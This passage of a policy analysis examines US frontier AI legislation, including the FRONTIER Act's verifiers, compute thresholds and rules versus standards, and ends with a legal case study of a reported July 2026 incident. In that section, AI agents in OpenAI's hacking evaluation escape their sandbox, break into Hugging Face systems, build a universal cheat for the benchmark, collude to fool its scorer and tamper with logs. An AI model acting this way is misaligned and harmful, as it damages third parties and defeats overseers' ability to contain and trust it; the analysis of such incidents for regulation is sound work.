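The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order based solely on an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending one, without having to weigh benefits. The order could suspend a model entirely or restrict particular users, purposes or ways of accessing it, and it could cover development and use inside the company. It would normally apply to fine-tuned versions too.

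The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes two stages of orders. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. The penalty for disobeying an order could reach $10 million per violation per day.

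This sequence deals sensibly with the information gap, because the secretary can act on incomplete evidence for a few weeks but needs a firmer case to continue. However, an IVO must refer a model to the secretary within 72 hours only if the model fails the benefits test in a way that also poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The general assistant passes the benefits test, so its IVO would have no duty to refer it, despite the 1 percent risk. The secretary could still act, but would have to learn of the danger from the IVO's ordinary reports or from someone else.

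### Reworking the bill since November 2026

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. That draft would have put CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, in charge of the IVOs, according to LawAI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also contained a clause restricting state laws for three years. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that clause, King reports, and the July bill would preempt state law on only a few subjects, including outside audits. By then the bill had six sponsors in the U.S. House, three from each party.

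In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, AVERI called the July version the strongest federal proposal so far, but asked Congress to clarify the auditing provisions and not to displace state laws until their federal replacements were ready. Federal assessments might not begin until 18 months or more after enactment, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first IVO with spare capacity received a license.

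On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of the version that would displace only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls this approach "floor preemption". The full text had not been published by November 29. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Neither account describes a change to who chooses the IVO or how it weighs benefits against risk.

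A federal floor would make those choices easier to correct because states could adopt stricter rules, whereas the July text would have barred them from imposing new duties on outside auditing of catastrophic risk. Under a floor, New York could let its regulator choose the auditor, or Illinois could require an auditor to judge a framework's quality. Companies would then face several audits with different questions, the patchwork that the technology industry wants Congress to prevent.

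Trahan may face competition from Representative Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as caucus chair in November. Lieu is drafting his own testing, auditing and disclosure bill with a federal floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On December 4, AP reported that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas would reach final legislation and had not agreed on preemption.

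### Who picks, who pays and what the verifier judges

Other laws and proposals use outside verifiers for different purposes.

| Arrangement | Who picks the verifier | Who pays | What the verifier judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act audit | The developer | The developer | Whether the developer substantially followed its framework |
| FRONTIER Act IVO | The developer, among licensed bodies | The developer | Whether safeguards make benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
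| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Whether the developer substantially complied with the Act |
| California SB 813 | A company that volunteers for an audit | The same company | Whether its system meets a standard identified under the law |
| California AB 1405 | Depends on the law or contract behind the audit | Depends on the law or contract | Depends on the law or contract |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Baker Botts does not specify | Baker Botts does not specify | The developer and its models, including any imminent listed risk |

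The Illinois auditor will need mostly records, such as the dates of promised tests and the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. An IVO would need much more, including access to the model and the staff who tested it. The FRONTIER Act gives it access to whatever is reasonably necessary and allows only "narrowly tailored" security restrictions. The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report, so the Under Secretary would know if a developer had restricted it.

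SB 813 gives a verifier no comparable right of entry, because developers do not have to hire one. A developer that does can stop cooperating if it objects to the questions, subject to its contract. A completed audit could help the developer in court, but the developer can abandon one that is going badly.

AB 1405, which also became law in 2026, regulates auditors instead of developers. It creates a state register of AI auditors, gives people a way to report auditors' misconduct, and sets rules for auditors' conduct. It does not require any company to be audited. The register could help companies avoid dishonest auditors, but companies looking for a lenient auditor can also use it.

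Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each covered developer. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts describes these evaluators as registered, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials must determine that an IVO is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate before it can start work. Registration may require little more than a name and a fee, though Congress could attach conditions.

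Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, said that lawmakers there were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, answered that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure. Without an agreed standard, even an independent auditor has little to compare the company with, but setting one would not remove the conflict of interest.

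### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets

The idea of licensed private verifiers comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to regulate AI directly, while self-regulation leaves companies answerable to nobody. They proposed that the government set the outcome it wants and license private regulators that can show they will achieve it. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to reach the government's outcome, and the government would check their results and withdraw licenses from those that fail.

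Under the proposal, private regulators could pay salaries that attract engineers from frontier laboratories, and their income would depend on doing the job well. King makes the same case for the FRONTIER Act. He expects IVOs to build reputations, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one, and he relies on the threat of losing a license to deter bias and careless work.

Competition among private regulators helps only if they all have to deliver the same outcome. The government can catch a lenient regulator if it can measure the result, such as the temperature of a freezer full of vaccines. Otherwise, a regulator can attract clients by asking for less. The outcome in the FRONTIER Act is the balance of benefits and catastrophic risk, which neither the government nor the IVO can observe directly.

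Suppose an IVO has two clients that each pay it $50 million a year. If it demands a costly delay from one of them, there is a one in five chance that the client will leave, an expected loss of $10 million. If it stays quiet, there is a one in 50 chance that officials will find out and revoke its license, which would cost it its entire $100 million yearly income, an expected loss of $2 million. The IVO does better by staying quiet unless the chance of discovery is at least one in ten. The very large tier would contain only a few companies, so every client would matter to its IVO.

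### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence about auditors who depend on the companies they audit comes from outside AI. Since the 1990s, the Indian state of Gujarat had required many polluting factories to submit yearly reports from private environmental auditors, whom the factories chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones.

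Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the readings at a random sample of the same chimneys and drains. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed with those checks earned more.

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7 percent of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, while the independent checks found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' reported readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

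Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. Their training and equipment were the same under both, which suggests that the incentives made the difference. But the researchers changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their work was checked together, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. A law that copied only the random assignment of auditors might achieve less.

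Bond ratings show a similar pattern. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did when Moody's charged bond issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

AI verifiers may behave better than Gujarat's auditors did, because they would work for famous companies watched by journalists and researchers, and the FRONTIER Act would make them sign their reports and risk their licenses. The annual audit resembles the Gujarat task because a second auditor could check whether a promised test took place, but an IVO's risk estimate can't be checked this way. An engineer in Gujarat could repeat a reading and compare the two numbers, whereas two honest IVOs could disagree tenfold about a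 model's chance of causing a pandemic. A biased IVO's estimate could therefore pass as ordinary disagreement, so the choice of verifier matters more when nobody can check its answer.

### The case for public supervisors

A government could do the verification itself instead of licensing private verifiers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, and federal examiners work inside the largest banks. The industries pay much of the cost through fees, but a plant cannot dismiss an inspector who finds a fault. Public supervisors can also compare every company's private results, use classified intelligence about who is trying to build weapons, and order changes.

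Government supervisors are not always strict. Some US banks could choose their supervisor by changing their charter, and the supervisor they left lost their fees. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, shortly before its loans collapsed, and Congress later abolished that office. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded the banks about twice as often as state examiners did. A supervisor's leniency seems to depend on its incentives and resources, whether or not it is a government agency.

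Staffing is the larger obstacle for AI. At Keith's panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center questioned whether existing federal agencies had the expertise and coordination to oversee the technology. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029, nearly seven times its current $15 million budget. King wants Congress to fund the center heavily even though the FRONTIER Act does not put it in charge of the verifiers. Better-funded government testers could at least give officials methods for judging an IVO's work.

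Congress could also keep private verifiers but stop developers from choosing them. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. A larger fee could pay the IVOs, and the Under Secretary could assign them. The bill also lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce an earlier finding, similar to the repeat readings in Gujarat, but officials would decide when to order them. If some of these checks were random, an IVO could not predict which reports would go unexamined.

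Assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because there may be only a handful of qualified IVOs, some with former employees of the developers they would examine. Changing verifiers often would also increase the risk of theft, since each new IVO would gain access to the developer's secrets. The Under Secretary could reduce this risk by assigning an IVO for several years and refusing to let the developer replace it early. The developer could then no longer punish a critical report by replacing the IVO, although the IVO might still hope for a contract with that company after its term ended.

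## Rapid change in capabilities and how a law can keep up

If officials assigned an IVO to the same developer for three years, the models it examined at the end would be far more capable than those at the start, and its original methods might be useless by then. Legislatures have a larger version of this problem because they often take more than three years to pass or amend a statute.

### Two years in California, five in Brussels

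METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a rough comparison. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's at 320 minutes. GPT-4 was still among the leading models when Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five weeks before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The horizon therefore grew about 90-fold in the 23 months between California's first frontier bill and a law in force. A March 2026 correction by METR cut recent values by up to 20 percent, which would still leave growth of more than 70-fold.

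METR's January table implied that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put it at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four months.

The European Union took longer than California. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the proposal had no category for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added one during the negotiations. The Commission gained its powers to enforce those rules in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. By then the leading models had passed 16 hours on METR's measure of task length, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that point.

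These figures show that a legislature cannot rely on amending its statute each time models improve. They don't show that models became 90 times more dangerous, because METR's tasks mostly involve software. Other measures have risen less dramatically. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index of model capabilities had risen steadily, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024.

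Some of the delay was also deliberate or political. Newsom's veto delayed California's legislation by a year. Wiener added the frontier provisions to SB 53 in July 2025, and Newsom signed the bill less than three months later. The EU gave companies two years between the Act's entry into force and the first possible fines for these models.

A legal text does not necessarily become obsolete as AI capabilities grow. SB 1047 and SB 53 both required developers to write a safety plan and follow it, and the growth in capabilities between the two bills did not make that duty outdated. A specific number or named test becomes outdated much faster.

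Congress has been even slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft into 11 bills because a single bill might have gone to eight House committees. By mid-September none had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Since Congress is struggling to pass its first frontier AI law, it will probably not amend that law every year.

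### Kaplow on rules and standards

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) offers a way to decide how much a law should settle in advance. It distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers set a speed limit of 55 miles per hour before anyone drives, while a judge applying a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed decides afterwards whether the speed was unreasonable.

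Lawmakers who write a rule have to do the research and settle the arguments first, but they do that work only once. Under a standard, drivers, lawyers and judges have to work out what it means in each case.

Suppose an agency could spend $30 million on a detailed rule for testing models before release, or $2 million on a general standard. Under the rule, each release costs the developer and the agency $500,000 in compliance work. Under the standard, each release costs them $4 million, because experts and lawyers have to argue about what testing is adequate. The rule costs $28 million more to make and saves $3.5 million per release, so it pays for itself after eight releases. If five developers each release four models a year, they reach eight releases in about five months.

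Rapid change limits how many times a rule can be used before it becomes obsolete. A rule that lasted 18 months, the length of time OpenAI relied on SWE-bench Verified, would cover 30 releases and save $77 million overall. If new capabilities made it obsolete after three months, it would cover five releases and lose $10.5 million. These invented figures count only the cost of making and applying the law, and leave out the harm from a rule that cleared a dangerous model, which could exceed all the savings.

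Catastrophes are rare, so on Kaplow's reasoning it would be wasteful to write detailed rules for judging each kind after it happened. An open standard such as reasonable care suits that task better. But developers decide many times a year whether to release a model, let their own staff use it, or treat an odd log entry as an incident. Safety law mostly governs those decisions, which are frequent enough to justify rules.

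The question also has to stay the same each time it recurs. Whether a developer tested its model before release is such a question, but whether a model gives a novice too much help changes form whenever models gain a new capability.

Kaplow also noted that a standard can turn into a rule once a court has applied it and later courts follow the decision. Conduct that happens often usually produces such decisions, but model releases may not, because nobody has a reason to sue over a release that harms no one. Developers under a broad duty of care would then pay to interpret it at every release without getting a ruling. A regulator could supply the missing guidance by reviewing releases and publishing its reasons.

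### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers rely on such a regulator at first and add rules later.

1. Set high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks "to an acceptable level". A few requirements can already be specific, such as the categories of information that developers must report about their models. Most should stay general, even in voluntary standards.
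2. Watch closely how developers apply the principles. Developers might have to submit safety cases, and regulators might station staff permanently in their offices. Regulators would need the power to correct bad practice, while independent evaluators tested models and checked that companies followed their own policies.
3. Build up regulators' expertise urgently, until they can judge a safety case without outside help.

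As best practices emerge and regulators gain expertise, the law should contain more rules. This change can happen faster for some requirements than for others. In the paper, the first question for each requirement is how specific it could sensibly be, and the second is whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail.

The paper's discussion of misuse shows why it favors waiting to prescribe specific techniques. For several years, developers taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. By 2024, research suggested that changing how a model internally represents harmful behavior might work better. A statute that named the older technique would have favored it just as a possible improvement appeared. The paper proposes that standards bodies set an objective, such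 as a level of resistance to jailbreaks, and let developers choose the technique.

The recommendations depend on seven assumptions:

- Risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better practices.
- Developers' incentives diverge from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
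- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Most of these assumptions still look sound. The developers can certainly afford lawyers. However, the assumption about incentives is a weaker guide than it seems, a limitation noted in the paper. Companies that neglect safety may interpret principles too generously, but they may also look for loopholes in rules.

The assumption about regulators' judgment matters most and has the least support so far. The paper assumed regulators would have, or soon acquire, some of the expertise needed to judge safety cases. Two years later, CAISI still has a small budget and the AI Office has a small evaluation unit. Judging a safety case may well be easier than writing a rule, but an agency without enough specialists can't do either well.

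American states have followed only part of the sequence the paper advises. California's SB 53 lets developers choose their safety measures, as the paper recommends for an early stage, but gives no official the power to correct a weak framework. Without close oversight, regulators have fewer chances to learn which practices work and should become rules. New York at least gave an agency the power to write rules later.

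US nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order, starting with concrete rules that the government's own experts wrote and moving toward principles later. The paper accepts that rules might be preferable from the start if three conditions all hold: adequate safety measures exist and policymakers can describe them, others can innovate about as well as developers can, and legal certainty is a central aim. The nuclear case suggests a fourth condition, that the government employs people who know enough to write the rules.

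### What would count as mature

The paper doesn't define when a practice is mature enough for a rule, though its condition that adequate measures exist is a partial answer. A stricter standard might require that independent teams get the same result from a method, that the result predict something outside the test, and that the method still work on the next generation of models.

| Practice | Can another team repeat it? | Does it survive a new generation of models? | Ready for a rule? |
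|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents by a deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-factor authentication for access to model weights | Yes | Yes, although attackers improve | Yes, as a minimum |
| Trials with novices for help with pathogens | Yes, at high cost | Probably, if the developer runs a new trial for each model | Perhaps a duty to run one, without a pass mark |
| Tests of whether a model behaves well | Results vary with the wording | Doubtful, because models may recognize the tests | No |

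The US government's biosafety manual sorts microbes into levels of danger and lists containment measures for each level, down to where to put the sinks for washing hands. It can be this detailed partly because a known microbe usually behaves much as it did last year. Frontier models change faster than that. If a safety practice needs three years of settled use before anyone trusts it, and models change substantially every few months, the rules might never be written.

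Developers would also have an interest in saying the science was not ready, and they hold much of the evidence. A legislature could counter this by requiring the agency to report each year on every major practice and either propose a rule or publish its reasons for waiting, which outsiders could then challenge.

### Courts and rule-makers

A broad duty of care needs no amendment when technology changes. If a cheap and effective safeguard appears, reasonable care may require it within months. But developers can't be sure it does until a court rules, and courts take years. Learned Hand's decision about tug radios came more than four years after the gale of March 1928, and the *Carroll Towing* decision came three years after the barge sank. In Germany, the Constitutional Court upheld the nuclear statute more than five years after the authorities granted the Kalkar permit.

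Courts can act much faster when asked to stop an obvious danger, because a judge can issue a temporary order within days. Such an order may determine what one company must do that week, but it gives other developers little guidance. Many lawsuits also settle without a ruling.

Agencies do not have to wait for an injury or a lawsuit, and one rule applies to every developer at once. But they can be slow, as the long wait for definitions under the 2022 cyberattack reporting law shows. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so an agency that stretches old wording to cover new technology is more likely to lose in court. Congress therefore has to clearly grant agencies the power to update a law.

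A legislature could combine specific rules with a general duty. The rules would cover recurring decisions, and the duty would let a court act against a developer that ignored a serious danger the rules had missed. The duty would apply to new dangers at once, although its exact meaning would remain uncertain for years.

### Ways of updating a law

The table compares several ways of updating a law. The last column shows how much the length of task that models can complete would grow in the time each one takes, if it doubled every four months. The figures for the longer periods are extrapolations, not forecasts.

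| Method | Example | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency rulemaking | First rule under the AI Kill Switch Act | 90 days | 1.7 times |
| Agency rulemaking | First rules under the FRONTIER Act | 180 days | 2.8 times |
| Periodic review | The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks | 1 year | 8 times |
| Periodic review | The FRONTIER Act's coverage thresholds | 2 years | 64 times |
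| Expiry date | The June draft's limit on state laws | 3 years | About 500 times |
| Standards body | A typical international standard | About 3 years | About 500 times |
| Guidance | The EU's advice on external evaluations | No fixed time | Depends on when officials write it |

Agency rules are binding law, but US agencies normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones before a rule takes effect. Companies can then sue. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists three such rulemakings, each with an ambitious 180-day deadline, for a new official who would be hiring staff at the same time.

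A duty to review a rule does not guarantee a change. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary would have to review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year but would update them only where the Under Secretary thought it necessary. California's arrangement is weaker because only the legislature can change SB 53's definitions. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change them.

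An expiry date means that whoever wants to keep a provision must get it renewed. The June draft's limit on state laws would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date suits that limit because it would have stopped states from responding to new dangers. But Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI," as Keith reports. His objection is strong because, by the table's arithmetic, the models that states had to leave alone in the third year would differ greatly from those Congress had in mind.

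Expiry dates are riskier for safety duties. The federal law that encouraged companies to share information about cyberattacks lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it temporarily six weeks later. If a frontier safety law lapsed in the same way, developers could drop precautions until Congress acted. A legislature could instead keep the duty in force, let only its numbers expire, and require an agency to set new ones.

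Officials can write guidance in weeks, because it usually needs no formal comment period. Guidance is not binding like a rule, but a company that ignores it risks an investigation. Skipping the comment period also removes a check on mistakes, especially if officials send the guidance privately, as the Commission did with its August 2026 advice. Standards bodies draw on more expertise but are slower. The European standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems missed their April 2025 deadline, and the EU later postponed the duties that relied on them.

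The FRONTIER Act also relies on private verifiers to keep methods current. An organization applying for a license would have to explain how it would update its benchmarks as frontier models changed. King argues that this makes the law durable. He says that only a few passages depend on today's models and that Congress could replace them without disturbing the rest. That may be true of the drafting, but he assumes that Congress will find time to do so.

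### The computing threshold

The main such passage is the definition of a frontier model, which sets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. In comments on a draft report about frontier AI policy for California, LawAI warned that numerical thresholds, such as those for training compute, are particularly likely to become obsolete. It still favors them. A model doesn't become dangerous the moment it crosses a threshold, but governments accept the same imprecision in other fields because a threshold keeps the law narrow.

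Cheaper hardware gradually makes a fixed computing threshold too low. If the price of computing fell by 30 percent a year, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost about $34 million in 2027. Companies far behind the leaders would cross the threshold, and the law would cover models that posed little danger.

As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold becomes too high, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2026 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵, an eighth as many, in January 2028. Using the ends of the plausible range, it would take between about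 a third and a twenty-eighth as many.

The FRONTIER Act deals with only one of these changes. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it. Yet the bill would require the Under Secretary to choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in hardware and algorithms. Suppose the Under Secretary found in 2028 that models trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations could guide novices through making a pathogen. The bill's criterion would call for a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary could only ask Congress to lower it.

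This gap would affect every tier of the bill. A company whose only advanced model used 9 × 10²⁵ operations would not be a frontier developer, however much it earned or spent, so the bill would not require it to have a framework, audit or IVO assessment.

There is a reasonable case for allowing only increases, because this stops an agency from extending the law to smaller companies without a vote in Congress. Pilz, Heim and Brown also argue, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), that the companies with the most computing power will usually discover dangerous abilities first, which gives society time to prepare before cheaper models catch up. That argument works fairly well for software flaws, because defenders can use the leading models to find and fix them. It works less well for pathogens, because two years' warning helps only if governments use it,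 for instance to screen orders for synthetic DNA or to stockpile treatments.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. It should rise as training runs grow if legislators want to watch the newest and least understood models, but fall as methods improve if they want to cover any model above a fixed level of danger. The FRONTIER Act's criterion matches the second aim, while the Act's power to raise the threshold mainly serves the first.

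King, who supports the bill, calls this a weakness. He thinks it is unsafe to assume that progress will always come from ever larger training runs, and he wants Congress at least to let the Under Secretary raise or lower the threshold. He would also like benchmark scores to be a trigger, although those scores have their own faults. Trahan's rewritten bill might change the clause.

The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations without new legislation, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk based on other evidence. SB 1047 would have required a California agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model from 2027.

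The AI Kill Switch Act sets its computing threshold at $100 million, measured at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast. If computing prices fell by 30 percent a year, $100 million would buy almost three times as many operations after three years, so the threshold in operations would rise without agency action. But a dangerous model that cost $40 million to train would still fall outside the law.

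Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but not below 10²⁵ operations. That floor would reassure small companies. If better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, as estimated, the Under Secretary could lower the threshold to keep up for about 27 months before Congress had to act again. A power to designate individual models, like the European Commission's, would cover a model that reached a dangerous ability with even less computing power.

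## The July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident under each kind of duty

A law can cover the right models and still not apply to an accident that happens before release. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests, AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Agents running on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, which powered some of the other agents.

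OpenAI and outside investigators have since published detailed accounts, so the duties can be compared more closely here than in the imaginary pathogen example.

### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off the filters that block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet, but they could get software packages through a shared internal service.

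OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on August 26, describes how the agents exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test. They used login credentials they found exposed online to compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process its data sets and downloaded four private code repositories.

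Three outside researchers also investigated on behalf of METR, working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved in the unsanctioned activity. The agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They then cooperated for several days on ways to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

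Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the agents on July 19. On July 20 OpenAI found that the agents had held credentials Hugging Face had already replaced, and it disclosed the connection a day later.

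OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for almost two months.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents leaving each other messages on the package service, and some reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| June 27 | Suspicious scanning of the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
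| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator-level control of the package service | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known routes |
| July 7 | No new alert | Restarted its hacking evaluations |

The agents reached the internet again on July 8. After the discovery on July 20, OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and cut off its research environment from the package service. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it. It also promised tighter network limits, automated security tests, monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and a central process for responding to incidents.

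### Reasonable care

The decision to restart on July 7 would be the strongest basis for a claim that OpenAI was careless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Suppose a two-week pause would have cost $5 million, and another escape would have caused $50 million in damage on average. Under Learned Hand's formula, reasonable care required the pause if it would have reduced the chance of an escape by more than 10 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible, because agents had exploited two different flaws in the same service within about a month.

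OpenAI has a reasonable defense. It had blocked the routes it knew about, and the agents escaped in July through a flaw that the service's developer had not known about either. Reasonable care does not require a company to fix a flaw nobody has found, but it may require the company to assume such flaws exist, especially when testing how well a model finds them. OpenAI could have disconnected the agents from the service before the restart, as it did on July 20. California courts do not normally accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, though a claimant might use it to show that the precaution was feasible.

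The outcome would probably depend on what OpenAI knew on July 7. The company writes that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting incidents, although responders had linked it to the ExploitGym run on June 27. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work, so poor internal communication would be a weak excuse. Staff messages about the restart would show whether anyone proposed a safer setup and, if so, why the company rejected it.

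SB 1047 would have helped less than its language suggests. Its ban on release did not apply to evaluation, and its general duty of care covered only harms on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The attorney general would have had to argue that the test environment created an unreasonable danger of harm on that scale. Showing that OpenAI had let agents break into another company would not have been enough.

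### A safety case for the test environment

OpenAI could have been required to justify its claim that no ExploitGym agent could affect systems outside the sandbox. The claim depended on the network controls, the security of the package service, and monitors that would catch an escape in time. A reviewer could have asked what would happen if the package service failed, and whether that one failure could defeat the other safeguards.

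Suppose the service had a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that the agents could find, and a separate barrier also had a 10 percent chance of failing. The chance that both failed would be 1 percent if they were independent, but 10 percent if the second barrier relied on the service. OpenAI drew the same lesson afterwards, writing that companies should never assume any single control is fully robust.

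A safety case written in April might have passed review, because nobody had found the flaws and no agent had escaped. By late May the case would have been wrong, because agents had reached the internet from environments meant to prevent that. A duty to keep the case current would then have required OpenAI to fix the environment or stop testing, and a reviewer with a veto could have refused the restart on July 7.

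That would have worked only if the reviewer had learned of the escapes, which OpenAI's incident leaders did not fully understand. A law that required safety cases would therefore also have to require staff to report evidence against them. OpenAI introduced this kind of documentation and review only in September, and no law required it in July.

### A prescribed containment rule

A prescribed rule might read: *a developer shall test hacking ability only where no route to the internet exists, and shall stop every such test within one hour of learning that an agent has left its permitted environment.*

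OpenAI's setup would have breached the first half before any agent escaped, because the agents were connected to a package service that was connected to the internet. An inspector could have seen this in a network diagram. The second half would have required OpenAI to stop testing after its staff saw agents on the internet in May.

The result depends heavily on how the rule is drafted. If it had banned only *direct* internet access, OpenAI could have argued that it complied, since the agents had to go through another system. The stricter wording would be somewhat less convenient for developers, who would have to copy approved packages into the sandbox beforehand instead of letting agents request them.

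The time limit would also have applied to an incident after OpenAI tightened its security. On September 20, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two hours until human reviewers intervened, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. A one-hour limit would have made that delay a breach if the rule covered training as well as tests.

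Rules on testing need to be paired with rules on containment, because a law that requires developers to measure a model's full hacking ability also requires them to run it without its usual safeguards, as OpenAI did. The AI Kill Switch Act would not meet this need, because it would let the government order a shutdown only after an incident outside structured testing.

### OpenAI's own framework

SB 53 was in force in July, so whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what it had promised in its published framework about models still being tested.

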